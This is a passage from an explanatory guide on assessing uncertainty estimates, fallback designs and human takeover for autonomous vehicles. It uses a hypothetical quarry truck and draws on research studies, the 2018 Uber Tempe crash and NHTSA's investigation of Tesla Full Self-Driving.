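The product is also the wrong calculation for a majority vote, which fails when at least two of the three labels are wrong. With two possible labels and independent errors, the vote would fail with a probability of 0.046.

A second rule takes the lowest estimate, here 0.1. This is valid if no estimate is ever too low, but in practice some are, and the rule tends to pick those. For example, if the true uncertainty is 0.1 each time and the estimates vary between 0.05 and 0.15, the lowest will usually be below 0.1.

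Taking the maximum, here 0.2, is safer but often too cautious. One blurred image with an uncertainty of 0.5 would outweigh any number of clear ones, and the truck would slow down unnecessarily. Even the maximum is too low if all three estimates leave out the same problem.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared these rules on 1,307 series of images from a German traffic sign collection, each showing one sign as a car approaches it. The team added nine simulated defects: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They used historical weather records and street locations to choose realistic combinations.

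For the comparison, the team used series shortened to ten images. The network misread 7.9% of these images when it classified each one alone. A majority vote over all the images so far reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. The team then tested how well each method estimated the uncertainty of the vote. Its new wrapper used the quality factors of the latest image and facts about the series, such as how many earlier labels agreed with the vote and how certain those labels were.

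| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wrapper, latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Product | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Minimum | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Maximum | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | Less than 0.000001 |
| New wrapper for series | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The product had a slightly better Brier score than the original wrapper, but nearly all of its unreliability was overconfidence. Groß and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to conditions that stay the same or change slowly through a series, causing the same mistake repeatedly. The maximum was almost never too low, but it had the worst Brier score because it was usually far too high. The new wrapper did best on all three measures.

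For 65.9% of cases, the new wrapper could give an uncertainty of 0.72% with 99.9% confidence. That still allows up to one error in about 140 outputs, which would be far too many if each error meant failing to stop for a person.

The network in the study also had an easier task than the quarry truck. Every image contained a sign, so the network never had to find one. All the images were within the intended scope, and the team built no check to detect images outside it. The calibration data came from only 392 original series, and the team reused each one in 28 simulated settings. A bound calculated as if all those images were separate trials will be too low for signs unlike the ones in the collection.

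### When a calibrated component leaves the system unsafe

Even when an uncertainty estimate is perfectly calibrated, safety depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Suppose the truck's software correctly estimates an 8% chance of failing to detect a person in dust, but the planning software slows the truck only when that estimate exceeds 10%. The truck will still drive at full speed towards 8% of the people in its way in those conditions.

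*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a Boeing system that warns pilots about vehicles on a runway before landing. A detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score, and a tracker combines the scores over time into a probability that the vehicle exists. The researchers compared four trackers with the same detector. One did not use the scores and missed 21.7% of the objects. The simplest tracker that used them treated each score as a true probability and missed 28.6%. Another used earlier data to interpret the average and spread of recent scores, and missed 20.4%.

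Poor calibration in the detector also harmed the simplest tracker most, because the more elaborate ones partly corrected for it. Deglurkar and colleagues conclude that checking a component's calibration on its own is not enough. However, the tracker with the fewest misses had a higher false alarm rate than the one that ignored the scores (7.9% against 4.8%).

The team's second system, a driving program, had to plan a path near another road user whose movements it could predict only roughly. When uncertainty was higher, one version kept further away and another stayed closer to the centre of its lane. The team scored safety by the smallest distance to other road users, with lower scores for larger distances. A planner that ignored uncertainty scored 0.46. The other two versions used the same uncertainty estimate as each other, but the one that kept away scored better, at −2.63, and the lane-keeping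 one scored worse, at 8.28. The same estimate can therefore make a vehicle safer or more dangerous, depending on how the planner responds to it.

A system may also become unsafe without any sign of uncertainty. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated drones that had to fly around obstacles. It uses "uncertainty" to mean erratic steering instructions, such as repeated changes of direction in front of a gap, rather than a probability of error. Three of the researchers labelled 731 flights in two sets as safe or unsafe and as certain or uncertain.

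In the first set, 9 of the 25 unsafe flights (36%) showed no marked uncertainty, and the drones flew steadily into danger. The same happened in 15 of the 138 unsafe flights (11%) in the second set. Of the flights that did show marked uncertainty, 16 of 32 (50%) in the first set and 43 of 166 (26%) in the second stayed safe.

The team also built a monitor that looked for unusual patterns in the drone's heading. It found 84% of the uncertain flights in the first set and 93% in the second. It did worse at warning of danger, detecting 13 of the 25 unsafe flights in the first set and raising 17 false alarms. On average, its first warning came more than 40 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle, which would leave plenty of time to respond.

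The flights had no wind and only two box-shaped obstacles, so the percentages don't apply to a quarry. But the steady, unsafe flights closely resemble what can happen there, since a truck that has not detected a surveyor will drive straight towards her without slowing down.

### What the supplier must show

The quarry company can't check a supplier's claim that its software is "99% confident" until the supplier defines what counts as an error. In the simulated pedestrian tests, a detection counted as correct if the area shared by the software's box and the true box was at least 25% of the total area the two covered. In the traffic sign study, an error was a wrong label in one image or one vote. The company needs to know how likely the truck is to fail to detect a person on the haul road in time to stop, and neither definition covers that.

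The supplier should say which recordings it used to build the uncertainty estimate, which to calibrate it and which to test it, and how many separate encounters the recordings show. The rules for keeping data sets apart and for checking simulated dust against real dust apply here too.

The supplier should then compare stated and observed errors in every situation within the operating limits. A useful entry would give the stated chance of missing a crouching person in light dust by day, say 5%, and the observed result, say 11 misses in 200 staged encounters. That is 5.5%, close to the stated figure. If the entry for thick dust at night also states 5% but lists 6 misses in 20 encounters, the estimate is much too low there, even though 20 encounters are too few to establish the true rate precisely. If a situation has no entry, the company should not let the truck rely on its estimate there.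 The company also needs to know at what value of the estimate the truck slows down or stops, and to see this happen in a test.

Finally, the company should ask how the estimate behaves outside the intended scope, where neither a conformal limit nor a wrapper's error bound is guaranteed to hold. If the operating limits exclude snow, the supplier can test the truck with dummies on a snowy day. Suppose the truck misses 30 of 100 dummies, while the software estimates a 2% chance of missing each one. The truck then needs a separate check that detects snow and triggers the fallback, because the software's own estimate will not trigger it.

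## What happens when the system is unsure, and who or what deals with it?

A reliable snow detector or a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate protects people only if something then slows the truck, stops it or keeps people out of its way. Before the truck starts work, the company and the supplier have to decide who or what will respond to each degraded state, which is called capability allocation. They can assign the response to the truck itself, a person, equipment at the site, or an operating restriction, which is a rule about where and when the truck may drive.

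### Who can detect the problem and act in time?

Suppose a passing vehicle raises a cloud of dust, and the remote supervisor needs five seconds to notice it and press the stop button. At full speed, the truck travels 40 metres in that time and another 17 while braking. The truck's own dust monitor raises its alarm after 1.2 seconds on average, or 10 metres, so the truck should handle sudden dust itself. The supervisor is a better choice when the truck has already stopped in front of something it can't identify, because taking a minute to decide then only delays the truck.

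The table gives an invented allocation for the quarry.

| Degraded state | Who or what detects it | Who or what deals with it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar stops working | The truck, in 0.2 seconds | The truck | Controlled stop |
| Sudden dust cloud | The truck's dust monitor | The truck | Slows down or stops at once |
| Dust building up over an hour | Shift supervisor, from the marker posts | Shift supervisor | 15 km/h below 40 metres' visibility, no driving below 15 metres |
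| Thick dust at night | Shift supervisor | Operating restriction | No driving |
| Poor satellite position below the wall | The truck, continuously | Site equipment | Lidar measures the position from surveyed posts |
| Wet road after spraying | Driver of the water cart | Shift supervisor | Lower speed limit until the road dries |
| Unidentified object, truck stationary | The truck | Remote supervisor | Checks the images before allowing a restart |
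| Film of dirt on camera and lidar | Fitters, before each shift | Fitters | Cleaning |
| Person hidden by what they are carrying | Nobody in time | Site equipment | Fence between footpath and road |

When neither the truck nor a person can detect a problem in time, as in the last row, only a barrier or an operating restriction is left. Someone still has to notice when a restriction applies, so the shift supervisor must be on duty whenever the trucks run at night.

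The company can check a row by creating the problem and timing the whole response. For the wet road, it measures the time from the first spraying until every truck has received the lower speed limit. If this takes ten minutes, the trucks drive too fast for ten minutes, and the water cart's driver should report before he sprays.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied largely on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

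| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
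| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman walking across the road, it discarded its record of where she had been. Without that history it could not calculate her movement, so she kept reappearing as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered them.

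By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), the limit Uber had set for the software. For such emergencies, Uber had programmed a one-second pause in which the software could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake at its limit only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, and the car hit her at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the pause would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force.

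The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators. Someone who watched the road constantly could therefore have prevented the crash, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

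Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed.

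After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. Its software now keeps an object's history when the classification changes, and brakes hard even when braking can only soften a collision. Uber also phased out the pause. At the quarry, the company could pull a dummy with a wheelbarrow across the road and ask to see the software's classifications and predicted paths. If the classification changes from person to vehicle and back, the predicted path should still lead across the road.

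### How fast may the truck drive?

A slower truck needs less warning. Its stopping distance is:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay between detection and braking, and a the braking rate. Suppose the quarry truck is allowed to travel at 10 m/s when empty, brakes at 2.5 m/s² and has a delay of half a second. It then needs 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 2.5) = 5 + 20 = 25 metres to stop.

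If dust cuts the detection range to 15 metres, the highest safe speed v satisfies 0.5v + v²/5 = 15, which gives 7.5 metres a second. At that speed, the truck travels 3.75 metres during the delay and 11.25 metres while braking. If the truck may be 3 metres closer to the person than its sensors indicate, it must be able to stop within 12 metres, and the limit falls to about 6.6 metres a second.

A loaded truck brakes at only 2 m/s², so it can travel at no more than 6 m/s if it must stop within the same 12 metres. On a freshly sprayed road, where it brakes at 1.5 m/s², the limit is 5.3 m/s. At full speed, the delay adds 4 metres to the loaded truck's 17-metre braking distance, so it needs about 21 metres to stop.

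The formula assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the empty truck at 1.4 metres a second covers more than 4 metres in the three seconds the truck takes to stop from 6.6 metres a second. The quarry's 15 km/h limit for thick dust allows for this movement. On a dry road, a loaded truck at that speed stops in 6.4 metres while the person walks 3.6 metres, a total of 10 metres.

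The company also has to ask what the supplier means by a detection range of 15 metres. If it is an average, the truck detects many people only when they are closer than that, and the calculation fails for all of them. The range should be the distance by which the truck has detected nearly everyone in that situation, including people who are crouching. If the truck never detects someone, a lower speed only gives that person more time to step aside.

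### Driving as if conditions were worse

The 3-metre allowance is a simple form of cautious adjustment, in which the system acts on a value worse than its best estimate. A fixed allowance has to cover the worst case, so it slows the truck even when the estimate is good. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes designs that adjust the amount of caution to the current uncertainty.

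Suppose the truck estimates its braking rate from the look of the road. Its best estimate is 2 m/s², the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the worst case is 1.5 m/s². The company accepts a 1% chance that the value the truck uses is too high.

One design takes a single cautious value, say 1.8, and checks whether the chance that it is too high is acceptable. In this case the chance is 2.3%, which is above the 1% limit, so the truck falls back on the worst case of 1.5. Another design uses the whole distribution to find the highest value that meets the limit, which is 1.77. With 12 metres of reliable range, this lets the truck drive at 5.7 metres a second instead of 5.3. Either design can also vary the limit, for example by setting it lower where fitters work than behind a fence.

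A 1% chance of overestimating the brakes is far too high where lives depend on them. If the company accepted only one chance in a million, the second design would use 1.52 and the truck would gain almost nothing over the worst case. Groß and colleagues found that imprecise estimates become useless when the limit is strict. If several estimates are uncertain, such as braking rate and detection range, they must share the permitted chance of error, so each limit becomes even stricter.

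In one simulation, commercial vehicles followed one another at 60 to 80 km/h and estimated how much grip the vehicle in front had. The best design cut the average safe gap from 14.7 to 10.4 metres, about 29%, when the follower reacted in 0.1 seconds. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the gap fell by only 13%. The researchers chose the weather and error distributions themselves and assumed the uncertainty estimates were correct. On a real truck, an overconfident estimate would make the gap too short to be safe.

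### A simple channel that can override the complex one

Simplex designs pair complex software with a simpler backup that takes over when the complex software is about to do something unsafe. Engineers can prove how the backup will behave under stated conditions, and the design doesn't depend on the complex software's estimate of its own uncertainty. Lui Sha introduced the idea for control systems, where a simple controller backs up a better but unproven one.

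*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, a version of Simplex for obstacle detection. Its simple channel uses geometry to look for objects in the lidar scan, without using machine learning or trying to identify them. A proof shows that this channel detects any obstacle at distance x whose height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

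On the truck, k might be 0.05 and b 0.2 metres. The channel would then be certain to detect a standing person 1.7 metres tall from 30 metres away, but a crouching person 0.8 metres tall from only 12 metres. The loaded truck could drive at full speed if it only had to detect standing people, but having to detect crouching people limits it to 6 metres a second.

When the main software misses an obstacle, Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop, even if the obstacle is beside the road. The 2026 design tries to avoid needless stops. When its simple channel detects a missed obstacle, it sends the obstacle's position to the main software, which plans a new path. The truck follows that path if it passes the simple channel's check and brakes otherwise.

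The simple channel, in turn, uses the main software's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that safety standards prohibit using unproven information in this way, but argue that it is acceptable if the borrowed function is independent of the one the simple channel guards. Lane detection meets this condition, but an earlier processing step that feeds the main obstacle detector does not, because a fault in that step could make both channels miss the same obstacle.

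The exchange can make the new design more dangerous than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault causes a dangerous action 50% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 80% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the simple channel 50% of the time. By the paper's formulas, the chance of a dangerous action is then 90% with the main software alone, 50% with Perception Simplex and 70% with the new design.

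The team tested each design ten times per scenario in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in its lane, the vehicle crashed every time when it ran the main software alone. With either Simplex design, it always stopped in time but never reached the end of the route.

No design crashed when the obstacle was close to the lane but not in it. The new design completed 7 of 10 routes, while Perception Simplex completed only 1 because it kept stopping for the obstacle. The team tested replanning separately in another simulator, where the vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes. On the other 10, the software did not change the vehicle's path early enough.

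These tests used stationary obstacles, clear daylight, working sensors and correct lane detection. Unlike a parked car, a fitter beside the haul road can step into the truck's path, and releasing the throttle may then not be enough. Dust is a bigger problem for using this design at the quarry, because a simple algorithm can't detect a person the laser doesn't reach. The company should ask the supplier which conditions its proof covers and what the truck does outside them.

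### Correcting what the software reports

Another approach keeps using the main software but corrects its outputs before the vehicle acts on them. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) collect pairs of true and reported positions in many kinds of weather. A second model learns from about 5,000 pairs which true positions could have produced each reported one. While driving, the system acts as if the most dangerous of these possible positions were the true one.

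For example, suppose the truck's software reports a person 20 metres ahead. If the true distance has ranged from 14 to 23 metres when the software has made such reports, the truck plans for 14. If the range in clear air is only 19 to 21, it plans for 19 and loses little speed.

The study simulated a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front. It tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three control programs. The car was safe in all of them when it had perfect information about positions, but with camera software it left its lane or hit the other vehicle in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog, but in no others. The correction made 33 of these safe, and drives took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect information.

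The other 12 failed because the second model's set of possible positions sometimes left out the true one. The safety proof requires the set to contain the true position every time, but on separate test data it did so only 91.2% of the time, missing it in about one report in eleven. If the person is 11 metres away and the set covers only 14 to 23 metres, the truck can hit him even when it plans for 14.

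The control program also seems to have affected whether such an error caused an accident. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one program, three with another and none with the third, on the same roads and in the same weather. A purchaser therefore can't assume the 73% recovery rate applies to another vehicle, and should ask for tests with the control software its own truck will use. The correction also can't help a person the truck hasn't detected.

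### When stopping is dangerous

If none of these measures is enough, the usual fallback is a controlled stop. Arizona's rules for cars without a person inside, which the NTSB quotes, require a vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, meaning a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop. An aircraft cannot stop, so it needs a fallback that keeps it flying. A quarry truck can stop, but it should not do so below a loose rock face, in an area cleared for blasting or across the only road an ambulance can use.

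It should also not stop suddenly in front of another truck. If both travel at the same speed v, the truck behind needs at least this gap:

gap = v × t + v² / (2 × follower's braking rate) − v² / (2 × leader's braking rate)

Groß and colleagues use a similar formula that also allows for the follower speeding up before it reacts. Suppose two trucks are travelling at 8 m/s. The empty one in front brakes at 2.5 m/s², and the loaded one behind brakes at 2 m/s² after half a second. The gap between them must be at least 4 + 16 − 12.8 = 7.2 metres. If dust hides the stopping truck and the follower takes two seconds to react, the gap must be at least 19.2 metres.

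In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit Uber's from behind. The NTSB does not give the causes, so needless braking may have contributed to many of these rear-end collisions or to none.

The supplier and the company should therefore mark safe stopping places on the map and agree what the truck needs to reach one. If the lidar fails in clear air but the camera still works, the truck might continue at walking pace to a lay-by 50 metres away, since it can stop from that speed in little more than a metre. If both fail, it has to stop where it is and warn the other trucks by radio. The trucks behind should start braking when they receive that message, without waiting to detect the stationary truck themselves.

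### The cost of caution, and limits on both errors

All of these designs sometimes slow or stop the truck needlessly, and people adapt. If a supervisor watches eight trucks and each stops needlessly once an hour, she must handle a stop every seven or eight minutes. She may start to approve restarts without studying the images, or a technician may raise a threshold to get through the shift. Uber added its one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that such a pause may be technically reasonable, but objected that the pause and the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable together removed protection that the car needed.

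A purchaser should therefore set a limit on missed dangers and another on needless stops. The limit on missed dangers can start from how often people are in the truck's way:

collisions per year = encounters per year × miss rate × share of misses that end in a collision

Suppose someone is in the truck's path in dust ten times a year, and one miss in ten ends in a collision because the person usually steps aside. If the company wants no more than one collision in 1,000 years, the miss rate must not exceed 0.1%. At the 8% from the earlier example, it should expect a collision about every 12 years. If a fence reduced the encounters to one in ten years, a miss rate of 8% would meet the target. The company could achieve more with a fence than the supplier could with years of work on the software, provided that the company has counted the encounters honestly.

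The limit on needless stops depends on how many the staff can handle properly. If each truck stopped once in ten working hours, a supervisor of eight trucks would have a stop to review about every 75 minutes, which leaves time to look at each one. The company can adjust the limit after a trial period by checking how long supervisors study the images before they approve a restart.

The supplier has to meet both limits in the same situation, with the same software version and settings. Otherwise it could use a sensitive setting to show few misses and a tolerant one to show few needless stops. Suppose the company allows the truck's dust monitor to miss up to 2% of dusty episodes and cause up to 50 needless stops in 500 hours. None of the three thresholds tested earlier meets both limits, so the truck needs a better sensor, a lower speed or less dust on the road.

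The company also has to prepare for someone switching a safeguard off anyway. The truck should record who did it and when, and slow to 15 km/h until the safeguard is back on, so that nobody can get the stone to the crusher faster by disabling it.

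## Can a person take over in time, with the right information?

The quarry's plan relies on people, including the remote supervisor who watches the trucks on screens, to handle several degraded states. Whether she can respond in time depends on how many trucks she watches, what the screens show and what she has practised. Human-system integration means designing people's tasks, displays, staffing, training and procedures together with the machine.

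These choices affect one another. Suppose the control room staff find the alert chime irritating and the supplier removes it. The supervisor now has to be looking at the right screen to notice an alert, so she can't safely watch as many trucks. If the supplier designs the screen and the quarry manager decides the staffing, both may fail to realise that removing the chime means the shift needs another person.

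### From the first splash of mud to the brakes

A handover begins when the data get worse. The system then has to detect the problem and send an alert, and the person has to notice the alert, understand what is wrong and act. All of this must fit into the time available:

time available = (distance to the danger − braking distance) / speed

Suppose mud splashes over half of the truck's camera lens. The lidar still works, and it is enough on a fenced stretch of road. But there is a pedestrian crossing 150 metres ahead, where the truck needs the camera to tell people from boulders. The loaded truck is travelling at 8 metres a second and needs 17 metres to stop, so it must start braking within (150 − 17) / 8 = 16.6 seconds. The times in this table are illustrative.

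| Step | Duration | Time since the splash | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck detects the mud | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 32 metres |
| The alert reaches the control room | 0.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 36 metres |
| The supervisor notices it | 2 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 52 metres |
| She opens the camera view and understands the problem | 5 seconds | 11.5 seconds | 92 metres |
| She decides and presses the stop button | 1 second | 12.5 seconds | 100 metres |
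| The order reaches the truck | 0.5 seconds | 13 seconds | 104 metres |

The truck needs another 17 metres to brake, so it stops 29 metres before the crossing. If the supervisor is writing in the shift log and takes six seconds to notice the alert instead of two, the truck stops 3 metres past the start of the crossing.

The company should therefore compare the time available with the slowest responses it can realistically expect, not the average. It also needs to time whole handovers, because one cause, such as a congested radio network, can delay the alert, the camera view and the stop order. Timing the steps separately still helps show what to improve. In this example, faster mud detection would save more time than a faster radio.

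Every image the supervisor sees is also slightly out of date. If the image has frozen, she may be looking at an empty road that the truck left a minute ago, so the screen should show how old each image is.

A safer design could have the truck start braking 25 metres before the crossing once it has detected the mud, unless the supervisor has cleared it to continue. If she is slow to respond or the radio link fails, the truck loses time but nobody is in danger. The design still fails if the truck does not detect the mud, because the supervisor then gets no alert and the truck does not brake.

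The truck has to handle sudden dust itself, because with a surveyor 30 metres beyond where the dust begins, there would be only (30 − 17) / 8 = 1.6 seconds for a person to take over.

### One supervisor, eight trucks

Suppose the supervisor watches eight trucks, and each needs her help once an hour for one minute. She is busy for only 8 minutes an hour, but if the alerts arrive at random, about one in eight will arrive while she is dealing with another truck. Those alerts will wait about half a minute on average, and a truck at full speed travels 240 metres in that time.

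If two supervisors share the alerts, both will be busy at once less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the trucks' problems are independent, but a gust of wind can raise dust across the whole quarry. If all eight trucks send alerts together, a single supervisor will reach the last one after seven minutes, and two supervisors will reach it after three.

The company therefore needs to consider more than the average workload when deciding how many trucks one person may watch. The trucks have to be able to wait safely, and the screen should list the most urgent case first. When the supervisor leaves the desk, either someone else has to take over or the trucks have to stop.

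### What experiments with drivers have found

Takeover times vary widely between people. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take control of a simulated self-driving car on a motorway when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been monitoring the car and about 6.1 seconds when reading a magazine, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The quarry truck would travel more than 200 metres in 26 seconds, so a design based on the median would fail for the slowest people.

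People usually respond faster in an emergency, but their response can be wrong. A driver has an advantage over a remote supervisor because he is already in the car and can look at the road. The supervisor first has to find the right truck on her screens and work out where it is.

One way to help is to show people how uncertain the system is before they have to act. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*. In their simulator, 59 Swedish drivers used an automated car in snow, and one group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. On average, that group took control faster when necessary, trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road.

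Drivers may reasonably look away if the display is reliable, since they can then save their attention for when it is needed. But if the system fails to detect that its data have worsened, the display will show no problem, and a driver who relies on it will be looking elsewhere.

Showing uncertainty can also distract people from other tasks. In *Automation transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues displayed it as a stylised heartbeat with a number while people in a driving simulator worked on a visual search task. The display led to safer takeovers, but it significantly increased workload and made the search task harder. The quarry supervisor also has seven other trucks to watch, and eight constantly changing percentages could easily slow her down.

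She also can't tell from a percentage what to do. "Uncertainty 8%" is less useful than an alert that includes the truck, the fault, what the truck is doing and a deadline: "Truck 5, camera half covered, will stop before the crossing in 10 seconds unless you clear it."

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, is investigating late warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD only assists the driver, who has to watch the road and be ready to intervene at all times.

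Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone to detect what is ahead, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras' performance. NHTSA is examining whether this software detects the problem and warns the driver early enough to respond.

NHTSA's investigation began in October 2024 with four reported crashes, and the agency has since identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In such a crash, the car does not brake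 and does not warn the driver that he must.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla judged that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes. "Affected" may mean only an earlier warning, and the assessment gives no reason to expect a different outcome in the other six.

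NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and the agency plans to analyse six more incidents that may be related. The agency is concerned about the updated software as well as the original. An investigation is not a finding that the product is defective. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

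The nine crashes can't show how often FSD fails in poor visibility, because that would also require knowing how many miles it drove in such conditions. NHTSA also believes that crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due on 12 August. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes, the design of the alerts and changes to the software. The investigation was still open when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) discussed it after another crash in October.

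The software has also changed since the nine crashes. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's release notes for a version that some customers began to receive in November. According to the notes, this version handles bad weather better, and its driver monitoring works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving modes. A purchaser of a system that has been updated in this way would need results for the version on offer, because old crashes and release notes don't show how well that version warns people.

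### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to The Independent's report on a separate investigation into traffic violations. The Model S owner's manual, in its section *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance.

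A driver who believes a system can handle poor visibility has less reason to take over when fog comes down. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each one is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in another that it "can operate in all conditions".

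Over-reliance means trusting a system in situations that it can't handle. It can develop even without misleading advertising, because people have little reason to keep watching a machine that has worked well for weeks. Digital Trends calls this automation complacency. The operator in the Tempe crash, who was streaming a television show, is an extreme example. In the October 2026 crash, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on, but they have not independently confirmed that FSD was active.

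Tesla Mag's *FSD et conducteurs endormis* (2026) reports that NBC News found at least 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in Teslas with driver assistance on. Videos can't establish how common this is. The article also describes a message that Teslas display to tired drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Tesla is thus recommending a system that needs constant supervision to drivers who may be unable to supervise it. By contrast, UN Regulation 171, under which the Dutch authorities approved FSD in April 2026, requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement and give increasingly insistent alerts when attention lapses.

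A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake and distrust the truck needlessly. After seeing it brake for dust clouds all week, she may stop it whenever the screen looks hazy, or drive it by remote control where its own software would do better. The quarry then loses working time, and remote driving may add a new danger because she would be steering by delayed images.

The company can measure both mistakes in a simulator. Suppose the truck stops in front of 100 objects and suggests a label for each, and the supervisor decides whether it may continue. The truck correctly labels 80 objects as harmless but mislabels the other 20, which are crouching people, as boulders. If she accepts 6 of the 20 wrong labels, her over-reliance rate is 30%. If she rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones, her rate of needless distrust is 10%. Her overall score would be 86% correct, which doesn't show that she accepted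 the wrong label for six people.

Training should therefore include cases where the truck is wrong, and show the supervisor where this happens most often. Telling her to "stay alert" or to trust the truck less is not enough, because she may stop it needlessly in clear air and still not know what to look for in dust.

### What an assessor can learn from the regulator's questions

A purchaser can adapt many of the questions in NHTSA's information request. The agency asks which kinds of poor visibility the system recognises while continuing to drive, which cause it to hand over, and which it can't recognise. It also asks for the time between successive steps, and for performance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The answers in this table are invented for the quarry truck.

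| Question | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Which conditions does the truck recognise and drive in? | Light dust, at reduced speed |
| Which conditions make it hand over? | Mud on the camera lens |
| Which conditions can't it recognise? | A thin film of dirt on both camera and lidar |
| How long from the first mud on the lens to recognition? | 4 seconds on average, 9 in the slowest of 60 trials |
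| How long from recognition to the alert in the control room? | 0.5 seconds on average, 3 when the network is busy |
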